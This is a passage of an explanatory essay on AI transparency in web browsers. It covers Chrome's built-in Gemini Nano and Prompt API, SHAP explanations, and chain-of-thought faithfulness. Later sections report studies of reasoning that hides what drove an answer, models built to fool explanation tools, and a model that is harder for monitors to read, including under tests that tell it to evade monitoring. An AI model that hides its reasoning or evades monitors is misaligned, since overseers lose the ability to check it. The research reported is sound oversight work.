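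The name OptGuideOnDeviceModel does not help users identify the model, since it mentions neither Gemini nor language. Hanff regards this as deliberate obfuscation. "OptGuide" is short for "optimization guide", Chrome's internal name for the component, so the engineers' habit of using internal names could explain the choice equally well.

Hanff's log also shows that four smaller models arrived at the same moment. He says they check whether text is safe and decide how to handle a prompt, the text that someone gives a language model. If Chrome refuses to answer a question, the refusal might therefore come from one of these models instead of Gemini Nano, and a user who looks only at the largest file would miss that possibility.

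Most of Chrome's code is public in a project called Chromium. In *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), the announcement that Chrome would offer the Prompt API to all websites, Google acknowledges that the feature depends on a model outside Chromium. A programmer can read the public code that sends text towards the model, Gemini Nano, and can find its weights on a computer, but cannot tell from either why the model classifies a particular message as a scam.

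### How a website uses the model

Suppose a cooking website wants to highlight comments that contain a question. With the Prompt API, its script would do the following:

1. It calls availability() for a text model that handles English. The result is "available", "downloadable", "downloading" or "unavailable".
2. After the visitor clicks something, it calls create() to start a session. Chrome downloads the model first if necessary, and the script can display the progress.
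3. It calls prompt() with a comment and an instruction such as "Does this comment ask a question?" It can also supply a schema, a description of the permitted format, that allows only "true" or "false".
4. It highlights the comment if the result is "true".

The session keeps earlier prompts and answers until they fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can use at once. Chrome then drops the oldest exchanges but keeps the website's general instructions.

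A visitor can read the prompt in the page's script, as with a page-supplied language model. But a developer who pauses the script can inspect only the model's input and output. The API does not expose the weights, the output of individual layers or the model's scores for possible next tokens.

In some respects, the person at the computer can find out more than the website:

| Information | Person at the computer | Website's script |
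|---|---|---|
| Is a model ready? | yes | yes |
| Which model version is it? | yes, from the folder name | no |
| How large is the model? | yes, from Chrome's internal page | no |
| How much text fits in a session? | through developer tools | yes |
| What do the weights contain? | only as a file of numbers | no |

Chrome also doesn't give ordinary websites access to two settings that affect how varied the model's answers are. Top-K limits the choice of the next token to the K tokens with the highest scores. Temperature determines how much more likely the higher-scoring tokens are to be chosen. At temperature T, a token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T). If K is 2 and the two tokens score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 62% and 38% at a temperature of 2.

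Browser extensions can read and change both settings. For websites, the group working on the API wanted something less dependent on a particular model, so in May it decided to test named modes (W3C, 2026). Developers could then choose how creative the answers should be without knowing which numbers suit the model, but a developer who got a strange answer would not know which numbers produced it.

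### Who chooses the model?

Mozilla opposed the API before Chrome launched it. A Hacker News reader quoted an example from Jake Archibald, who wrote Mozilla's objection. At home, Archibald was using a Gemini model to write announcements for a speaker with a British voice. The text sounded American, so he told the model about the voice, and it produced a crude imitation of British speech. He then had to add instructions to tone that down. Another model might not need these corrections, and they could make its answers worse.

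Archibald concludes that developers will write prompts for one model, test them on it and treat other models as faulty. Even a better model could then give worse results on existing websites. CyberInsider reports that he expects developers to start detecting which model is in use and changing their sites' behaviour to suit it, much as they once wrote different pages for different browsers.

He also objects that developers must accept Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Some of its restrictions go beyond what the law requires. If a visitor enters forbidden text on a website and the browser's model processes it, it is unclear whether the visitor, the website or Google is responsible. Mozilla also questions Google's claim that developers strongly supported the API, because the evidence consisted of a small survey, a few forum posts and outdated references.

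Maciej Stachowiak of WebKit, the browser engine behind Apple's Safari, raised a related concern, which he called "calcification". If many websites came to depend on the quirks of Google's model, changing the model could break those sites. He asked what Google would do then, since it seemed risky to wait for the damage before making a plan.

Chrome's engineers accept that outputs vary but think a common interface is still useful. Domenic Denicola, who designed the API at Google, recommends on his blog, domenic.me, that developers use fixed output formats or choose tasks where some variation is harmless, such as captioning pictures. A schema can guarantee that the cooking website gets "true" or "false", but not that the answer is right. Denicola also expects most sites to treat the model as an optional extra, and agrees with Mozilla that Google's usage policy doesn't suit a web interface.

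Rick Byers of Google argued that doing nothing was risky too, because people might leave the web for closed chatbot apps. He was willing to have Chrome deliberately break websites' dependence on a model's quirks if necessary.

In the discussion of Bogadi's announcement, Alex Russell, who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, asked how important features could rely on a model without a version number. Reilly Grant, a Chrome engineer, answered, "The browser picks the model." If every website chose its own, people would need a separate large download for each site. Grant said he could be persuaded to reveal the version, but feared developers would then write code for particular versions instead of checking what the browser can do.

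Both sides have a reason to worry about telling websites which model they are using. But a developer who does not know the model cannot tell whether a new error comes from chance, a changed setting or a different model. According to a summary by daily.dev, Mozilla has proposed a browser extension with a similar interface that would let developers specify the model. Developers could then test against a known model, though users might have to download several.

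Chrome released the API in version 148 anyway, in spring 2026. Edge had planned to do the same with a different model, but Russell announced on 4 May that Edge would keep the feature off for now and continue its trial. On 22 May, the people who approve changes to Chrome's engine asked the team for a public set of tests, readiness to change the API, an open-source implementation with similar results, and reports on what happens when Google changes the model. Google had switched from the second version of Gemini Nano to the third during the trial, but Grant said there were few users, so the switch is weak evidence of how a model change would affect the wider web.

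Some of Chrome's other interfaces hide even more of the process. According to Denicola, when a page requests a translation from Japanese to Korean, Chrome translates the text into English first and then into Korean. Japanese and Korean both mark politeness in their verb endings, but English does not, so translating into English can lose distinctions that the translation into Korean cannot restore. Denicola prefers to hide the English step from developers so that Chrome can change its method later, but knowing about it would help someone investigate why a translated letter sounds rude.

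### The privacy cost of naming a version

Revealing more about the model also makes fingerprinting easier. One bit of information can divide visitors into two equal groups, and two bits can divide them into four. On Hacker News, Denicola estimates that Chrome's model reveals slightly less than two bits beyond the browser version. He counts whether the computer can run the model and whether Chrome has downloaded it.

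A computer that cannot run the model will not have downloaded it, so there are only three groups. Suppose 60% of visitors cannot run it, 25% can but do not have it yet, and 15% have it. The average amount of information is then:

H = −(0.60 log₂ 0.60 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15) ≈ 1.35 bits

Exact version numbers could reveal much more about users if Google introduced new models gradually. If 1% of users had the newest version, the version number would reveal about 6.6 bits of information about each of them, because it would distinguish them from the other 99%. Combined with other details, such as time zone and screen size, this could identify some people.

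A website can still identify a model whose version is hidden by sending it a few chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. This takes time and computing power, which deters some trackers. Hiding the version also deprives developers who only want to reproduce an error of the easiest way to do so. Chrome could reduce this conflict by showing the version in its developer tools, where the user can read it and decide whether to include it in an error report. Bogadi's announcement suggests that Chrome's internal pages with more detail on the model might work for this.

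### Hiding where the model runs

The API's design document uses the phrase "execution location transparency". In software engineering, a layer is often called transparent if programs can ignore it, so here the phrase means that the same website code should work whether the model runs on the device or on a server. This is close to the opposite of what transparency means to a visitor who wants to know where her text goes.

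Grant (2025) confirmed that a browser could follow the specification using only cloud services, although Chrome and Edge used only on-device models. Website developers therefore cannot promise every visitor that the browser will process text on the visitor's device, and can only rely on what each browser maker states.

Denicola says some developers might want to require a local model for privacy, but whether the API should allow this is undecided. He cites a warning from W3C's reviewers against treating "local" as private and "cloud" as not private. Some companies operate servers with strong privacy protections, and some browsers run entirely in the cloud and send only a picture of the page to the user. A local model does not guarantee privacy, because the cooking website's script can still send the comment and the model's answer to the website's server.

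If a visitor disconnects her computer from the internet after the model has loaded and the model still answers, it is running on her device. This test would not rule out a browser that uses both a local model and a server model and sends only difficult prompts to the server, a design that members of the TAG discussed in 2025. The browser maker could show in the browser's settings where the model runs, without giving websites another detail for recognising visitors.

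### The review that W3C's reviewers withdrew

On 26 August 2025, before Chrome's launch, Marcos Cáceres posted a review on behalf of the W3C TAG, according to the group's records. Under "Opaque model selection", the TAG objected that developers have no defined way to find out which model is in use, so they often cannot reproduce errors. The TAG withdrew the review the next day.

Denicola (2025) replied within an hour that the review was full of mistakes. The review quoted two passages that did not appear in the API's design document. It said developers could not require a fixed output format, although the document had a section explaining how. It also missed existing text on privacy and on preventing websites from misusing a visitor's computing power.

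Denicola suspected that a language model had invented the quotations. The TAG's notes from 11 August contain a remark that Cáceres's draft looked as if ChatGPT had written it. On 27 August, the TAG took full responsibility, apologised for the inaccurate review and rescinded it, but did not explain how the mistakes had arisen.

Denicola did not list the passage on model selection among the errors, and Grant later confirmed that the browser picks the model. The withdrawn review does not represent the TAG's position, but the concern about model selection did not depend on the false quotations.

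The group then examined the API again. In November, Cáceres (2025) reported that the group considered experiments with such interfaces important but could not reach consensus on this one, and the TAG closed the review. When Bogadi announced the launch the following April, the review's status was "Issues addressed". Byers pointed out that 14 issues based on the TAG's feedback were still open. The Chrome team had resolved the three of them that it considered obstacles to the launch. Most of the rest concerned risks that Byers thought Chrome should accept and learn from.

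### Local models in Edge and Firefox

In its trial of the Prompt API, Edge uses Phi-4-mini, a language model whose weights Microsoft has published, so researchers can examine the original without extracting anything from the browser. But the copy in Edge may be quantised, and so differ slightly from the original.

Firefox has no Prompt API, but it uses smaller models for its own features, including translation and image descriptions. Mozilla publishes the weights of its translation models and the programs that train them. Researchers can therefore study both the finished model and how Mozilla made it, which is not possible with the file that Chrome installs. Firefox users can also see their downloaded languages in the settings and delete them individually.

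Firefox's translation models have a narrow purpose, so a user who deletes the Korean models knows she is losing Korean translation. Gemini Nano serves several Chrome features and any website that calls it, so she can learn less from its name and size about how it affects her browsing. This would be true even if Google published the weights.

Choosing a different model is harder, because none of the three browsers lets ordinary users replace its built-in model the way they can change their search engine. Extensions can partly make up for this. Denicola mentions one called aibrow that provides the same interface with other models, so a website's code can run unchanged. The website might not detect the substitution, but the user would know about it from having installed the extension.

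### When the model is on a server

Chrome can also use both local and remote models without making the difference obvious. In version 147, Hanff saw an "AI Mode" button next to the address bar. The button sends questions to Google's servers, even if Gemini Nano is on the computer. Less visible features, such as the writing help in a text box's menu, use the local model.

Hanff argues that a reasonable user who knows about the local file would assume that AI Mode uses it and that her questions stay on the device. He considers the label misleading under European guidelines on deceptive design. He did not test what users believe, and many have probably never heard of the file. Still, the name "AI Mode" does not indicate where the processing happens, and turning off the local model does not turn off the button. A short label such as "uses Google's servers" would address the problem without revealing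 anything about the weights.

When a website calls a remote model, the browser's developer tools show the request the page sends and the answer it receives. For example, a shop's assistant might send a visitor's question with her last five purchases, and she could see both in the network panel. If the page sends the data to the shop's server first, she cannot see what the server forwards to an AI company. The server may add instructions, search results or facts from her account.

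A user can check whether a local model's version has changed since yesterday, but for a remote model she has to rely on the provider's word, even if the answer includes a model name. Providers can replace a model, change its instructions or send different users to different versions without changing any code in the browser. If the same question gets a different answer the next day, the user cannot tell whether the provider made one of these changes or the output simply varied at random.

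### Assistants that act on pages

Some browser assistants also click buttons, fill in forms and move between websites on the user's behalf. To check such an assistant, the user needs to know what it did as well as what it answered. Suppose she asks one to book the cheapest morning train to Leeds, and it buys a ticket for the afternoon. Her browser's ordinary history shows which pages the assistant opened there, but not which boxes it ticked or what it typed.

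A useful log would record each action with its time and page, the data the assistant entered and whether the user approved the step. The browser can record this reliably even if the model runs on a server, because the browser performs the clicks. If the log shows that the assistant selected "after 12:00", the user can see where the booking went wrong but not why the assistant made that choice.

Providers keep records too, and Google, for instance, can save Gemini conversations in the user's account. These records may contain the request and the final answer but omit the steps between them. Some assistants display their steps beside the page as they work, which helps only if the user is watching or can return to the list later. The text may also include generated explanations of the assistant's actions, which need not match what produced them.

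The quality of the log also depends on how the assistant operates the page. An entry such as "clicked at position 412, 230" is hard to interpret once the page has changed. Websites may soon be able to offer assistants named functions through WebMCP, a proposed interface that the W3C group was preparing for review in May 2026. The same step could then appear as "choose departure: 14:05", which a traveller can understand without knowing anything about the model. A detailed log also creates a privacy risk, because it could contain her address, her card number and every page the assistant read. Keeping the log on her device and letting her delete entries would reduce that risk, but an employer or auditor might then find it incomplete.

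## Do explanations of single outputs make up for an unreadable model?

Someone who is refused a loan on a bank's website needs to know what counted against her, and perhaps what she could change, but she doesn't need to understand the whole model. A post-hoc explanation is meant to show why the model gave this one output. It is produced by a separate method after training, without altering the model.

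For models that process forms, pictures or short texts, an explanation usually scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. A language model can also describe its reasoning in words, and this description is often the only explanation available to people who use a chatbot that runs on a server.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

Suppose the bank's model scores an applicant using only her income and her years in her current job. It gives 0 points from neither fact, 10 from income alone, 20 from years in the job alone, and 50 from both. Together, the two facts add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and an explanation has to divide those 20 points between them somehow.

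In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's gains among its members. Each member's share, called its Shapley value, is the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the members could join. For the applicant, income adds 10 points if it is counted first. If it is counted second, it raises the total from 20 to 50, adding 30 points, so its average is 20. Years in the job add 20 points when counted first and 40 when counted second, so their average is 30. The two averages add up to the 50 points the applicant received.

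For n features, the score of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, which is always ½ when there are two features. The second bracket is how much adding i to the group changes the output, where v(S) is the output when the model is given only the features in S.

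The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the features. Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, because every earlier subset can occur with or without it. Two features have 4 subsets, and 20 features have 1,048,576. For the blur model's 110,592 inputs, the number of subsets has more than 33,000 digits.

SHAP, a family of methods from 2017, estimates Shapley values instead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, and an older method called LIME as variations on one idea. Both run the model on many altered copies of an input and fit a simple linear model to the results. For an applicant with 20 features, Kernel SHAP does the following:

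1. It picks a sample of subsets, perhaps 512 of the million.
2. For each subset, it keeps the applicant's real values for the features in the subset and replaces the rest with background values, such as those of a typical applicant.
3. It runs the model on all these inputs.
4. It looks for one score per feature, so that adding up the scores in a subset comes as close as possible to the change in the model's output.

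The last step weights each subset by its size. A subset of s of the n features has the weight (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 20 features, a subset of one has a weight of 0.05, and a subset of ten has a weight of about one millionth. A feature's effect is easier to see when the feature is alone than when it is mixed with nine others. If the fit covered every subset, these weights would make it return the exact Shapley values.

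The choice of background values can reverse an explanation. If the model favours high incomes, an income of £40,000 gets a positive score against a background of £30,000 and a negative one against £60,000. Both scores are correct, but the applicant would conclude from the first that their income helped the application and from the second that it hurt.

### WebSHAP

WebSHAP, which W3C lists as a mitigation for the risk about complexity, brings Kernel SHAP to web pages. Zijie Wang and Duen Horng Chau introduced it in *WebSHAP* (2023), which says that explanation methods often need a dedicated server. Such a server would defeat one purpose of running models in the browser, which is privacy. If the bank's page calculated the decision on the applicant's phone but used the bank's server to explain it, the bank would still receive her financial details.

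A developer has to give WebSHAP the input to explain, background data, and a function that runs the model and returns probabilities. The library returns one score per feature. It doesn't use the model's layers or weights, so it works the same way for a set of decision trees and a neural network. Zeros are the simplest background data, but the median or a sample of the developer's data can give more accurate scores.

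The calculation is mostly multiplying arrays of numbers, which graphics processors do well. WebSHAP speeds it up by using the graphics processor through WebGL.

The library comes with three demonstrations that run entirely in the visitor's browser.

| Demonstration | Model | What gets a score | Speed of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | XGBoost, a large set of decision trees | fields of the application | immediate |
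| Image classifier | small convolutional network with four categories | 16 segments of the picture | real time |
| Toxic comments | compact transformer with 8-bit weights | tokens of the comment | about 5 seconds for 50 tokens |

In the loan demonstration, an imaginary bank predicts whether an applicant will repay on time, using a model trained on data from LendingClub, an American lender. The visitor can change a field, such as the applicant's income, and see the new prediction next to the new scores.

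The image demonstration shows how much the method has to simplify. A 64 by 64 pixel picture in three colours has 12,288 input numbers. A separate program first divides the picture into 16 segments, which reduces the number of possible subsets to 65,536. WebSHAP then replaces segments with white and measures how the probabilities change. If one segment contains both the rim of a cup and part of the table, the scores cannot show which of them the model used.

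A developer could examine the blur model in the same way. To find out why it blurs a caller's elbow, she would pick one pixel on the elbow and score how much each of 16 segments of the frame affects that pixel's output. The scores might show that the chair behind the elbow lowers the probability that the pixel belongs to the caller. She would then know to investigate the chair, but the scores would not show how the layers combine it with the elbow, so the network would be as hard to read as before.

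Wang and Chau claim real-time explanations only for models of moderate size with a moderate number of features. The toxicity demonstration already takes 5 seconds for a short comment, and a language model's context window can hold thousands of tokens.

WebSHAP does not appear to be actively maintained. ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, dates its last change to 29 March 2023, two months after the project began. The directory last updated that record in August 2025. By contrast, the Python library SHAP had reached version 0.51.0 by May 2026. WebSHAP may still work, but a bank that put it on a public website would probably have to maintain it itself.

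The method's usefulness also depends on how the model reaches the user. WebSHAP works well with a model supplied by the page, because the script can run the model hundreds of times without using the site's servers. The Prompt API returns text without probabilities, so a developer would have to repeat each question many times and count the answers to estimate them. For a remote model, testing 512 altered inputs requires 512 requests to the server, even with a single set of background values. The provider can avoid that traffic by calculating the scores itself, but then the user has to trust the provider's explanation as well as its decision.

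### Scores from a developer who wants to deceive

Slack and colleagues tested whether it is safe to trust such explanations. Using three real datasets, they built models that made their decisions on the test data purely by race or gender, then used LIME and SHAP to explain those decisions. The models decided by race for the data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and 1,994 communities in the United States, and by gender for the data on 1,000 loan applicants in Germany.

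Slack and colleagues report that the standard versions of both methods did not flag race or gender as an important feature in any test case. A regulator who relied on these explanations could have approved a model that refused loans to everyone of one sex.

The researchers designed the models to mislead, so the result does not show how often ordinary explanations go wrong. The result matters when a company has a reason to hide something and an outsider has only the explanation to go on. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to make LIME and SHAP harder to fool. An auditor who can choose the inputs can check more directly, by submitting pairs of real applications that differ only in gender and comparing the decisions.

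### What an honest score leaves open

Scores can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. The small network from earlier outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so it outputs 0 both when the two inputs are on and when they are off. If an explanation compares the first case with the second as its background, it gives both inputs a score of zero. Turning on either input raises the output if the other is off and lowers it if the other is on, and these effects cancel out. Yet with both inputs on, switching either one off would change the output to 1.

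*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear, two properties that people usually count as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the background. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

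The applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her points. Suppose income is the model's only input. At £40,000 she gets 50 points, and the background applicant gets 10. Completeness fixes the score for income at the difference, 40, regardless of how the model scores incomes near £40,000. One model might give 55 points at £41,000 and another 45. Both produce the same explanation, although a raise would help her under the first and hurt her under the second.

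Bilodeau and colleagues treat a question about a model's behaviour as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. A method of reading the scores has one success rate for models where the first hypothesis is true and another for models where the second is true, each measured on the model where the method does worst. Someone who ignores the scores can get 50% on both by tossing a coin, or 100% on one and 0% on the other by always answering "rises". The theorem shows that no method of reading complete and linear scores can guarantee a better combination of rates than such guessing.

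The theorem requires that the background include values outside the range the question is about, and that the family of models be flexible enough to bend near the applicant's values without changing elsewhere. Even one distant training example can meet the first condition, and reasonably large networks of ReLU units meet the second. The scores work as people expect for linear models, which can't bend in this way. The gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls at the applicant's values, is also reliable for a very small change in one feature.

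In tests with randomly chosen polynomial models and eight standard datasets of tables and images, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods can fail on average as well as in the worst case. This matters in practice because researchers have used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that certain entry requirements for clinical trials made no difference to patients' measured survival. A value near zero does not establish this for a flexible model, as the two-input network shows.

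One recommended approach is to decide on the exact question first and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, an applicant who wants to know what another £1,000 of income would do can change the income field and look at the new decision. Checking one change takes only one run, whereas complexity theory rules out efficient, guaranteed answers to some questions about every possible input.

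Correlated inputs cause another problem. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together in the bank's data. The bank trains its model twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. A faithful explanation has to rank the two features differently for each version, so the ranking changes when the bank retrains, even if its decisions hardly change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, under such conditions, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A computer has checked the core of the proof.

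In this theorem, a "complete" ranking puts every feature above or below every other, which is not what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by the word. A bank could give up completeness and report income and rent as tied. This would be less satisfying to read but would still hold after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* also includes a template for disclosing the instability to users and regulators.

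### How people read the scores

Even a correct explanation helps only if its reader understands it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use two interpretability tools, SHAP's Python library and a viewer for additive models. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The participants tended to overtrust and misuse the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

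These people build models for a living, and a loan applicant would presumably do no better with a bar chart showing a score of 20 for her income. In its ethics note, W3C warns of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine-learning system's recommendations too much. A neat chart may also lead people to trust the explanation too much.

A defender of SHAP can answer much of this criticism. The method divides the difference between an output and a background among the features, and does so correctly by its own rules. It is not meant to predict what happens when someone changes a feature. Slack and colleagues' result depends on a dishonest developer, and misread charts are a reason to train people and design better charts. On this view, the fault lies with people who use SHAP for questions it was not designed to answer.

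The defence is fair, but accepting it means giving up the use of SHAP that matters most to the applicant. She wants to know what would have led to a different decision, and SHAP is the wrong tool for that question. She probably doesn't care how many points each of her details added to or subtracted from an average person's score.

The method is still useful for suggesting what to test. Suppose a developer's toxicity detector flags a friendly comment, and WebSHAP attributes nearly the whole score to the word "gay". She can replace that word in a hundred harmless comments and count how many decisions change. The count is evidence about the model, and she used the WebSHAP score to choose the word. An auditor of a form with 200 fields can likewise use scores to choose which fields to test first. Both must be free to run the model as often as they like, which a model supplied by the page allows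 but a remote one may not.

### Reasoning in words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, resembles an explanation and is much easier to read than a list of scores. For instance, if a shop's AI assistant recommends a laptop, the text might compare the battery life of three laptops and conclude that the second lasts longest.

The comparison is faithful if it matches what produced the recommendation. The model computes each token from thousands of internal numbers, and part of that work can happen without appearing in the text. Someone who sees only the text cannot directly check whether the recommendation depended on the batteries or the brand name. Researchers therefore change something and check whether the answer and the text also change.

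In an early study, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then let the model answer, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. If the answer stays the same when only the first of five steps remains, the other four probably did not produce it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could often reach the correct answer despite such changes.

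Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. This may be because a capable model doesn't need the steps, so the finding is not clearly direct support for the claim that complexity reduces transparency. Similarly, someone who already knows that 17 and 25 make 42 can write out the addition correctly for a pupil, even though she didn't use those steps to get the answer. The study also predates the reasoning models that now handle most difficult questions, so it is more of historical interest than a guide to current products.

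Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a superficial cue planted in a question and then justify the answer on other grounds. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models in a similar way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asking questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

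How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logical puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single percentage for the model's faithfulness would hide this difference. *Lie to Me* also summarises a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, though the study tested only one type of hint.

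Ordinary visitors to a website don't plant hints in their questions, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions without hints. Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant whether the first laptop is heavier than the second, and later whether the second is heavier than the first. If it answers yes both times and gives a plausible argument for each, at least one argument was made to fit the answer. The study found this kind of unfaithful reasoning in practice. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

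All these tests use a model's behaviour as evidence of faithfulness. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. The tests can reveal a problem with the written reasoning, but passing them doesn't prove that the reasoning is complete.

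### How much can a monitor learn from the text?

For some purposes, written reasoning doesn't have to be complete. If a shop wants to know whether its assistant favours one brand, the reasoning only needs to mention the brand when the brand determines the answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this weaker property "monitorability" and measures it by having a second model, the monitor, read the written reasoning and try to predict something about the first model's behaviour.

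OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three types:

- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: a task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
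- Outcome: the researchers can measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it from the text.

The score combines how often the monitor detects the property when it is present with how often it correctly reports its absence. OpenAI calls the score g-mean², which is usually defined as the product of the two rates. A monitor that detects the property in 80% of the cases that have it and correctly reports its absence in 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it never reports an absence.

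In OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did far better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. The paper describes most of the leading models in its comparison as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI examined only two training runs.

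In an experiment on model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by up to a factor of 100, and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could do about as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI had reason to expect this, because a larger model does more calculation per token and so can work out more without writing it down.

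This is better evidence for W3C's claim about complexity than the comparisons of image models, but it is still limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. It measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming. The small model is more readable, but it uses more compute because it writes many more tokens, and it is slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

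OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that models reveal little in their answers to the user but more in their chain of thought.

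People on the web mostly see a model's answers, which are less informative than its chain of thought. Providers don't have to display the full chain of thought, and some show only a summary or nothing. A visitor who asks a shop's assistant "Did you pick this because of the brand?" therefore usually gets only the answer. The shop may not see the reasoning either if it rents the model from a company that withholds it.

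### A less monitorable model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to OpenAI, these findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers instruct the model to evade monitoring. They are a setback after the December results, which could suggest that written reasoning would remain a useful check as models improved.

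OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports this decline under ordinary conditions, in a separate set of results from the evaluations described above. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Astra still scored lower when the monitor could read everything the model had written.

Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and was more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments but not in two others. One of those two used health questions with a patient's opinion added. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of it, so the monitor could hardly detect the influence.

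Astra's visible behaviour, by contrast, was easier to monitor than Sol's. Flaws in the tests explain only part of this difference. On the same health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often. In this case, a visitor who reads only the answer could learn more from Astra than from Sol, while a company that reads the reasoning would learn less.

Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This fits the explanation for Lanham and colleagues' result, since a model that doesn't need to write down its steps is less likely to reveal them. OpenAI is still investigating the causes and considers auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought increasingly important.

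The company also argues that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding about monitorability but disputes whether all of Astra's better behaviour is good news. A model can behave better and still give people less evidence of why. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

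OpenAI has released test data and code so that researchers and competing companies can measure the monitorability of other models, although some of the tests rely on private data. Measuring it also requires access to the full chain of thought, which an ordinary visitor to a website may not have.

A shopper can still test an explanation by changing her question. If a shop's AI assistant recommends a laptop for its battery life, she can describe the same laptops again with the brand names swapped. If the assistant then picks the laptop with the same brand name instead of the one with the same battery life, the reason it gave was incomplete at best. She would have to repeat the test several times, because the answer can also vary at random.

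## Can a model's internal workings be made readable?

A shopper who swaps brand names can learn whether the brand affected a recommendation, but not how. Someone with the model's weights can also look inside the model for a pattern of activity that stands for the brand. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

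Most researchers take a trained model and try to separate its overlapping internal features. Others change the training so that the model is easier to read from the start, which usually makes it perform worse.

### Separating overlapping features

In the pentagon example, a network stored five features in two numbers, so neither number had a meaning of its own. Sparse autoencoders, which Colin and colleagues used on image models, are meant to separate features that overlap in this way.

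To build a sparse autoencoder for a language model, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations, the list of numbers that one layer produces for each token. The autoencoder then processes each list, x, in three steps:

1. An encoder, E, turns x into a much longer list with one number per feature. A layer that produces 2,000 numbers might get an autoencoder with 100,000 features.
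2. The autoencoder keeps only the K largest numbers, perhaps 50, and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder, D, has a fixed direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's number and adds up the results to get x̂, which should be close to x.

x̂ = D · TopK(E · x + b) + c

Here b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts them, together with E and D, to reduce the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one:

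loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Other versions add a penalty to the loss for every active feature instead of fixing K, so researchers have to balance accurate reconstruction against using few features. Either way, the autoencoder has to represent each token with a few features, so it tends to learn patterns that recur in the text. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

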